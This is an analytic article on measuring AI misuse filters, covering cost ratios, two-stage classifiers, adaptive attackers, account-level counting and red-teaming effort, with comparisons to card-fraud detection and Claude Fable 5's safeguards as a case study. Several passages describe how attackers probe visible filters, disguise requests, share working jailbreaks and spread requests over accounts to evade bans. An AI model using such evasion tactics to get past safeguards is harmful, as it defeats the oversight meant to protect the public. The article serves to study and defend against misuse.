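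That comparison can be a range, because the best threshold is often the same for many cost ratios. Medical statisticians use net benefit to find out when it changes:

net benefit = (TP − FP · t / (1 − t)) / N

Here t is the break-even probability and N is the number of cases. The factor t / (1 − t) equals C_FP / C_FN, so net benefit counts the harmful cases caught and subtracts the false alarms, weighting each by how bad it is relative to a miss. A net-benefit curve plots net benefit against t.

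The next table shows net benefit per million cases, of which 100 are harmful. The strict threshold has 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate, and the loose one has 98% recall and a 2% false positive rate. Flagging nothing always has a net benefit of 0.

| A miss is as bad as | Strict threshold | Loose threshold | Flag everything | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 false alarms | −10 | −1,902 | −99,890 | Flag nothing |
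| 100 | 80 | −102 | −9,899 | Strict |
| 1,000 | 89 | 78 | −900 | Strict |
| 10,000 | 89.9 | 96 | 0 | Loose |
| 100,000 | 90 | 97.8 | 90 | Loose |
| 1,000,000 | 90 | 98 | 99 | Flag everything |

The loose threshold is best when one miss is as bad as about 2,400 to 490,000 false alarms. Two people who put the ratio at 5,000 and 200,000 should therefore choose the same threshold, even though their estimates differ by a factor of 40. Anyone who wants to block everything has to argue that one miss is worse than about 490,000 false alarms, and others can dispute that claim.

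Outsiders can also use a filter's precision to work out how bad a miss must be for its flags, taken together, to be justified. A miss must be at least as bad as (1 − precision) / precision false alarms, which is the number of false alerts per true alert that fraud departments already track. At a precision of 1.8%, a miss must be at least as bad as about 55 false alarms.

### The cost of a false alarm depends on the action

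So far, a false alarm has had one fixed cost. In practice, it ranges from a line in a log that nobody reads to the loss of an account that someone needs for work. A measure of the filter should therefore match what happens after a flag:

| Action | Cost of a false alarm | Suitable measure |
|---|---|---|
| Silent logging | Storage and some loss of privacy | Recall at a fixed flag rate |
| Human review | Minutes of staff time | Precision at k, and recall on the most serious cases |
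| Fallback to a weaker model | A somewhat worse answer | Fallback rate on harmless requests, and the loss in quality |
| Refusal | No answer | Recall at a fixed false positive rate, for each group of users |
| Ban | Loss of the account | Precision per account, and the share of bans reversed on appeal |

The same score can trigger different actions at different thresholds. Suppose that, compared with a wrongful refusal, a miss is 10,000 times as bad, a needless fallback to a weaker model is a tenth as bad, and a wrongful ban is 1,000 times as bad. The break-even probability is then 0.01% for a refusal, 0.001% for a fallback and 9% for a ban. These figures assume all three actions are equally effective. If a fallback prevents only half the harm, because the weaker model still helps a little, its break-even probability doubles to 0.002%.

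Misuse reviewers, like fraud investigators, can read only a limited number of cases, so a filter used for human review should put the most serious cases first. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) have Claude give each of its own conversations a priority score for review. At a 1% false positive rate, this flagged 94% of the high-priority conversations but only 78% of all those that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful.

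*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, shows how pass rates differed when safeguards diverted tasks to a weaker model on Agents' Last Exam, a test of AI agents. Claude Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that its safeguards diverted to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. The overall rate of 22.0% implies that the safeguards diverted roughly 15% of the tasks. The 5.2-point gap is only a rough measure of how much diversion lowered the pass rate on those tasks, since they may have been harder or easier than the others.

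Comparing the same model with and without safeguards on the same tasks avoids this problem. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are one model with different safeguards. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that, in Anthropic's own results, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because cybersecurity filters reacted to tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

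### Two stages, two thresholds

A company can respond to a first alarm with a minor action and take a more disruptive one only after a second check. In the newer filter from Cunningham and colleagues, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple calculation on numbers Claude already produces while writing its reply. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier. The system then combined the scores from both stages and would have refused 0.05% of traffic.

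That is 55,000 escalations and 500 refusals per million exchanges. Users don't notice an escalation, and it takes only some computing time, so the first threshold can be very low. The table shows how precision changes between the stages, assuming that one exchange in 10,000 is harmful and that each stage catches 95% of the harmful exchanges it receives.

| Stage | Exchanges received | Harmful | Flagged | Harmful among flagged | Precision |
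|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000,000 | 100 | 55,000 | 95 | 0.17% |
| Second | 55,000 | 95 | 500 | 90 | 18% |

On these assumptions, the second stage wrongly refuses about 410 of the 54,905 harmless exchanges it receives, or 0.75%. Its false positive rate can be that high because the first stage has already cleared most harmless traffic. But the second stage receives only exchanges the probe flagged, so many of the harmless ones are hard to tell from harmful ones. It also can't recover the five harmful exchanges that the first stage let through, so the first stage needs high recall above all, and the refusal rate matters only for the system as a whole.

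Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than their other classifiers did. This would be a serious fault in a filter that refuses requests, but it matters much less in a first stage.

The design's main benefit is that it uses less computation. An earlier two-stage version, whose first stage was a small language model, escalated about 10% of traffic, and the first stage accounted for about 77% of the computation. The version with the probe uses an eighth as much computation in total. The final system's refusal rate was slightly higher, at 0.050% compared with 0.036%. People trying to break it found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, compared with five in 569,000, but these counts are too small to show that it is safer.

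The two-stage design doesn't explain most of the 87% fall in refusals that Anthropic reports since its first Constitutional Classifiers. When Cunningham and colleagues built their own version of the older design, it refused only 0.073% of real traffic, and the final system's rate was about 32% lower than that.

### Claude Fable 5's safety margin

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026 with filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). When a filter triggered, Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user received a notice. Anthropic said at launch that it had tuned the filters conservatively and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. They triggered in under 5% of sessions on average.

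*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) calls this a deliberate "safety margin". The filters block requests that are probably harmless but have a small chance of being harmful, which follows from the cost rule when a miss would do great harm. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It blocked almost everything in biology because narrowing the filter first would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

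The 5% figure gives a rough estimate of how much worse a miss must be than a false alarm to justify this choice. If the filters triggered in exactly 5% of sessions, one session in 10,000 was harmful, and the filters caught every harmful session, there were about 500 needless fallbacks for each correct one. The margin was then worthwhile only if preventing one harmful session justified at least 500 worse answers. If one session in a million was harmful, it had to justify about 50,000. For requests at the edge of the margin, the ratio must be even higher, because they are less likely to be harmful than the average flagged request.

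Users complained immediately. Silicon Canals reported that Fable 5 couldn't explain what prions are (misfolded proteins that cause disease) without switching to the weaker model. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* calls the biology and cybersecurity filters frustrating but says Anthropic was within its rights.

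Another safeguard, which limited Fable 5's help with developing advanced language models, drew stronger criticism. At first, users couldn't see when it was active. Anthropic explained, in a statement quoted in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, that hidden safeguards can have a narrower target and so cause very few false positives. But each false alarm is worse, because users don't know they are getting a weaker answer and can't object. Anthropic apologised, telling Fortune (2026) "We made the wrong tradeoff", and made the safeguard visible. It warned that this would cause more false positives for a time, because a visible safeguard is easier to work around.

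One miss had far worse consequences for Anthropic than its direct harm would suggest. Researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to show how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic found in tests that several weaker models could do the same. But after the US government learned of the researchers' report, it imposed export controls on June 12, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users until July 1. A company in this position has reason to block more than it would if it counted only the harm to victims.

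When Fable 5 returned, a new filter blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. Later changes reduced false alarms:

| Date (2026) | Change | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| July 1 | New cybersecurity filter | More false alarms in routine coding and debugging |
| August 7 | Narrower biology filter | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
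| September 1 | Claude Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer cybersecurity false positives in Claude Code |
| November 9 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 55% fewer blocked requests in early tests |

The September figure comes from MacRumors (2026) and the November figure from Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. The three reductions can't be multiplied to get a total because they apply to different things: biology fallbacks, mistaken cybersecurity flags for users of one product, and blocked requests of any kind.

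Some of the margin remained after these changes. The August update still sent questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model. On its help page for Fable 5 and 5.1, Anthropic tells users to expect high fallback rates even for routine cybersecurity work. For professionals, it relies instead on checking who they are. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards. This fits the cost rule even if a miss does just as much harm, because the same request is less likely to be harmful when it comes from a verified laboratory.

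A company can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, which lets more harm through, or by improving the classifier, which can avoid that. Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as strong as its predecessor's. If so, the 55% reduction came from a better classifier, but a count of blocked requests can't distinguish that from a drop in recall.

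## What do the metrics mean when attackers adapt?

Converting a filter's precision from one base rate to another assumes that its recall and false positive rate stay fixed as harm becomes rarer or more common. This assumption is usually reasonable in medicine, because a disease's symptoms don't change in response to testing. It is less reliable for fraud and AI misuse, because people notice what gets stopped and try something else.

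### When the base rate and recall change together

Mao, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Fraud Detection System Using Dynamic Risk Features*, describe the problem using two probabilities. If X stands for a payment's features and Y for whether it is fraudulent, then:

p(X, Y) = p(X | Y) · p(Y)

The base rate is p(Y), and p(X | Y) describes what fraudulent and genuine payments look like. At a given threshold, recall and the false positive rate depend only on p(X | Y), so a base-rate conversion changes p(Y) and holds p(X | Y) fixed. Mao and colleagues, most of whom worked at Microsoft, note that both often change at once. Fraudsters test a detector constantly, and when they find a gap they place many more orders. Fraud then becomes more common just as the detector gets worse at catching it.

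Take a filter with 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate, and a million cases of which 100 are harmful. Attackers then find a gap and add 300 harmful cases, of which the filter catches only 10%:

| | Before | After, if recall had stayed at 90% | After, in fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful cases | 100 | 400 | 400 |
| Caught | 90 | 360 | 120 |
| Missed | 10 | 40 | 280 |
| Flag rate | 0.109% | 0.136% | 0.112% |
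| Precision | 8% | 26% | 11% |

Misses have risen from 10 to 280, but the flag rate has barely changed and precision has improved slightly. An operator who monitors only flag rate and precision would see no sign of a problem.

### A game between filter and attacker

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) began the mathematical treatment of this problem. Methods for handling ordinary drift let the data change over time, but not in response to the classifier. The paper instead models a game in which the attacker knows the classifier and makes the lowest-cost alteration that gets each harmful case past it. If that would cost more than a success is worth, the attacker leaves the case as it is.

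One test used 2,412 genuine emails and 481 spam emails. A simple spam filter missed 94 of the spam emails, for a recall of 80%, and wrongly flagged two genuine ones. A simulated spammer then made up to 20 small changes to each spam email. The filter missed 408 spam emails with the least effective kind of change and all 481 with the most effective, but still wrongly flagged only two genuine emails. On a ROC graph, the filter's operating point moved straight down, from 80% recall to as low as zero, so the attack could not be detected from its false positive rate.

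A filter designed with the spammer's strategy in mind missed only 93 spam emails when the spammer made the most effective changes, and it flagged no genuine ones. But this filter was given the exact penalty the spammer incurred for each change, and the spammer didn't expect the filter to adapt. When the researchers let both sides keep adapting, the filter's performance continued to alternate between two levels, so a measurement would have depended on the round in which it was taken.

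*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2016) studies the trade-off that attackers face when they adapt to a classifier, since an attack that is harder to detect may also be less effective. AI misuse involves the same trade-off. Cunningham and colleagues tested two ways of disguising requests from a filter, and Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. Recall counts a miss as a complete success for the attacker, even when the disguise makes the answer worse. Despite these losses in accuracy, Cunningham and colleagues were concerned, because the large difference between the two disguises suggested that attackers could find one that reduces accuracy less.

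### How quickly fraud detectors go out of date

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues measured how much worse a fraud detector performs when its training data is old. They compared a detector trained on the latest seven days of payments with one trained on eight days that ended a week earlier. The first is unrealistic because banks don't have complete labels that soon.

| Payments | Training data | Precision of alerts | AUROC |
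|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Latest week | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| 2013 | A week older | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| 2014–15 | Latest week | 0.63 | 0.96 |
| 2014–15 | A week older | 0.57 | 0.94 |

A one-week delay reduced alert precision by about a tenth in the later data and by more in the earlier data. AUROC fell by only 0.02 or 0.03, but the average false positive rate, which equals one minus AUROC, rose by half in the later data, from 4% to 6%.

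A detector trained once and never updated had an average card precision at 100 of 0.20 on the 2013 data, compared with 0.24 for one retrained daily. On the later data, which covers ten months, the figures were 0.23 and 0.24. (One sentence in the paper states the reverse, apparently by mistake.) Both detectors did best in February 2015, the month with the most compromised cards, so a comparison is fair only over the same days.

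Part of the decline comes from cardholders changing their habits, for example during holidays. The kinds of fraud also change. According to Stripe's *How we built it*, the company once dealt mostly with stolen cards and now sees a growing share of card testing, in which criminals rapidly check large numbers of cards.

Banks may be late to notice that a fraud detector is getting worse. *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection* (2019) observes that most studies diagnose drift only after a detector's errors have increased. Counting those errors requires labels, which often arrive one to six months after the payment, according to *Proactive Detection of Model Degradation in Financial Fraud Prediction with Delayed Labels* (2025). In that paper, Sethi, Gupta and colleagues trained a second model to predict when the fraud detector would be wrong. On two private datasets from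 a payment network, it identified failing detectors before the labels arrived.

Fraud researchers allow for drift by testing in time order. The Fraud Detection Handbook says that the payments used to validate a detector should come after those used to train it. A test that mixes weeks at random would let the detector learn from frauds that happened after the payments it is tested on. The Handbook also describes prequential validation, which repeats the test with both periods shifted in time. The spread of the results gives a margin of error.

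Even a time-ordered test can't show how fraudsters will respond to a new detector, because the frauds in the test data were committed by people trying to get past the old one. Collections of past jailbreaks have the same limitation. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the best probe built by Cunningham and colleagues missed about 1.4% of successful attacks. The attackers were not trying to defeat that probe, and it would probably miss more attacks from people who were. Cunningham and colleagues recommend regular human red-teaming for this reason.

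### The price of another attempt

If a filter has 95% recall and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts gets through is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. For 20 attempts, that is 64%. The table gives the chance for other levels of recall:

| Recall per attempt | 1 attempt | 20 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 88% | almost 100% |
| 95% | 5% | 64% | 99.4% |
| 99% | 1% | 18% | 63% |
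| 99.9% | 0.1% | 2% | 10% |

These figures assume that failed attempts have no consequences. If the operator bans an account at its first flag, an attacker with one account succeeds only if the first attempt gets through, which has a 5% chance. If the ban comes at the third flag, the attacker fails only if the first three attempts are all flagged, so the chance of success is 1 − 0.95³, or 14%. In general:

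chance of success = 1 − recall^(flags before a ban · accounts)

An attacker who has 20 accounts and loses each at its first flag again has a 64% chance of getting through. Bans therefore help more when new accounts are harder to get. Stripe reports that people who abuse AI products cycle through free trials and set up multiple accounts.

A thief can lose the card after a failed attempt, much as a misuser can lose an account. Criminals can also test cards cheaply. The amount an attacker stands to lose by trying therefore differs only in degree between fraud and misuse.

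Real attempts aren't independent, which can help either the attacker or the defender. Suppose 95% of disguises never work on a filter and 5% always do. The filter then has 95% recall on a random sample of disguises. An attacker who picks one disguise at random and repeats it 20 times has only a 5% chance of success, but once they find a disguise that works, they get through every time.

### Shared methods, single successes and unseen misses

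An attacker who finds a disguise that works can share it. Recall may be 95% on a varied test set but close to zero among people who all use that disguise. A stolen card number, by contrast, stops working once the bank blocks the card. But fraud methods spread too, and Stripe's fraud team meets every week to discuss trends found through research into the dark web. Sharing is therefore another difference of degree, although a jailbreak that works on many questions is more useful to others than a single card number. Defenders in both fields respond by keeping details secret. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues had to invent an example of a blocking rule because the real ones are confidential, and Anthropic removes details from its public safety roadmap partly to avoid informing attackers.

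Card fraud and AI misuse can differ fundamentally in how many successes an attacker needs. A fraudster earns more with each payment that gets through, so raising recall from 95% to 97.5% roughly halves the loss if the fraudster doesn't try more often. For someone who needs a single answer about a weapon, the same improvement raises the average number of attempts from 20 to 40, which that person may well be willing to make. Other misuse, such as phishing, is more like fraud because the attacker needs many emails to work.

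A weapons project might also need many answers. If it needs eight and each attempt has a 5% chance of evading the filter, the attacker will make 160 attempts on average and trigger about 152 flags, which gives the operator many chances to notice the attack.

Banks learn of many missed frauds from victims' complaints. AI misuse filters lack such complaints, but flags on an attacker's failed attempts partly make up for this. If a filter has 95% recall, an attacker triggers 19 flags on average before the first success. Staff who read everything else from the flagged account may then find the miss, just as fraud investigators review all recent payments on a suspicious card. For persistent attackers, then, banks and AI providers differ only in how likely they are to learn of a miss. But an attacker who needs one answer and already has a working method may never trigger a flag, and there is no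 cardholder to report the miss.

### Requests, accounts and groups of accounts

These examples count attempts, but a ban applies to an account, and the choice of unit changes every metric. Suppose 10,000 accounts make 100 requests each. Ten of the accounts are abusive, and each of these makes ten harmful requests. The filter flags 50% of harmful requests and 0.1% of harmless ones. If its errors are independent, the results are roughly:

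| What counts as a flagged case | Cases | Harmful | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A flagged request | 1,000,000 | 100 | 50% | 0.1% | 5% |
| An account with at least one flag | 10,000 | 10 | 99.9% | 9.5% | 1% |
| An account with at least three flags | 10,000 | 10 | 95% | 0.015% | 86% |

The filter and the traffic are the same in each row. Repetition makes abusive accounts easy to find, but it also means nearly a tenth of innocent accounts get at least one flag. Requiring three flags removes almost all of those innocent accounts. The 86% is probably too high for real traffic, because false alarms are not spread evenly, and a biologist whose work resembles misuse could easily collect three flags.

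Attackers can also adapt to the unit being counted. If each of the ten abusers spreads their ten harmful requests over ten accounts, the filter still flags half of the requests, but the three-flag rule catches almost none of the accounts.

Published figures for misuse filters also use different units, so they can't be compared directly. Claude Fable 5's visible filters triggered in under 5% of sessions at launch, while Anthropic's newer Constitutional Classifiers flagged 0.05% of exchanges. Rates per session can be much higher because a session can contain many exchanges. For example, if a session had 50 exchanges and flags were independent, a flag rate of 0.1% per exchange would affect 4.9% of sessions.

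*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it expected a hidden safeguard in the same model to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations made up 0.1% of traffic, the safeguard would have affected up to 30% of their requests.

Some misuse is visible only when requests are combined. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks spread over multiple sessions and accounts. Checking each interaction separately and then deleting it is therefore not enough. Anthropic kept data for 30 days from Fable 5 onwards, but many companies, especially in regulated industries, found this hard to accept. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, customers can store the data themselves while an automated system checks a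 rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse.

The system entered public beta in November 2026. It links requests that may each look harmless and creates a "Safety Case" for the customer's security team, according to Pogorelec (2026), *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*. One target is the use of stolen access keys. Requests made with a stolen key look ordinary one at a time, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. Many payments with a stolen card also look ordinary individually, so banks compare each payment with the cardholder's history and may score the card as a whole.

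When the unit is a group of linked requests, precision is simple to define. Security staff can investigate each Safety Case and count how many were right. Recall would require knowing how many misuse operations there were, including those that nobody linked. The false positive rate is even harder, because requests can be grouped in countless ways, so there is no obvious number of harmless groups to divide by. Customers review the cases, so Anthropic could calculate overall precision only if customers shared their findings.

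### Hours per successful attack

Human red-teaming captures adaptation, because testers learn from each failed attempt. Cunningham and colleagues asked testers to find one method that would make a protected model answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A method counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it answered more than five of the eight, each with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. They tested four systems:

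| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts per vulnerability | Methods that answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, rebuilt | 695,000 | 13 | 53,000 | 4 |
| Single classifier for whole exchanges | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 | 1 |
| Two-stage filter | 569,000 | 5 | 114,000 | 0 |
| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 198,000 | 0 |

These counts don't measure recall, because they compare methods with queries. Some queries may have been harmless, and others may have passed the filter without producing anything useful. The attempts also aren't independent, because a tester may make thousands of them while developing a single method.

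The result is more informative as a measure of effort. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, and the one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find. The total is much larger because it includes the hours of everyone who failed. With only one success, the average effort per success is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 300 hours to tens of thousands. No method found on the final system answered all eight questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model. On the older design, testers who found such a method needed 27 hours on average, and the only one found on the single classifier took 100 hours.

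These hours estimate the attacker's cost, in Dalvi and colleagues' terms, and a filter deters people who value success at less than that. A bounty programme measures it only for the people who take part. No participant fully defeated the two-stage filter, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Testing in the final system's programme was easier in some respects than real misuse would be, because attempts used up no credits and testers could see sample questions and the grading criteria. The highest reward was $35,000.

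The effort of finding a way past the filter is also needed only for the first success. Once somebody shares a working method, others can use it with almost no work until the developer fixes the filter. Cunningham and colleagues found that software faults elsewhere in the system could also let attackers through, however good the classifier was.

### Safeguards that attackers can see

Attackers learn faster if they can tell when a filter has caught them. This is why Anthropic expected more false positives when it made Fable 5's hidden safeguard visible. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's June 2026 statement: "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust".

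A simple model gives an idea of what this robustness could cost. Suppose the scores of harmless and harmful requests both follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, and the filter has 90% recall at a false positive rate of 0.1%. By probing the filter, attackers learn to lower their scores by one standard deviation:

| | Recall | False positive rate | Precision at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
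| Before probing | 90% | 0.1% | 8% |
| After probing, same threshold | 61% | 0.1% | 6% |
| After probing, lower threshold | 90% | 1.8% | 0.5% |

Restoring recall to 90% multiplies false alarms by 18. Testing a filter only on people who haven't probed it will greatly understate the false positive rate it needs to reach that recall in use.

Banks face the same choice, because a thief whose payment is declined learns that something looked wrong, even though the bank keeps its rules secret.

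Hiding the refusal itself also hurts the operator. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* argues that it cuts off users' reports of false alarms, which had helped Anthropic make earlier filters more precise. After the change, one reader commented that Fable 5 had handed the task to the weaker model while checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. The weaker model's work was good enough that the reader wouldn't have known about the switch without the notice.
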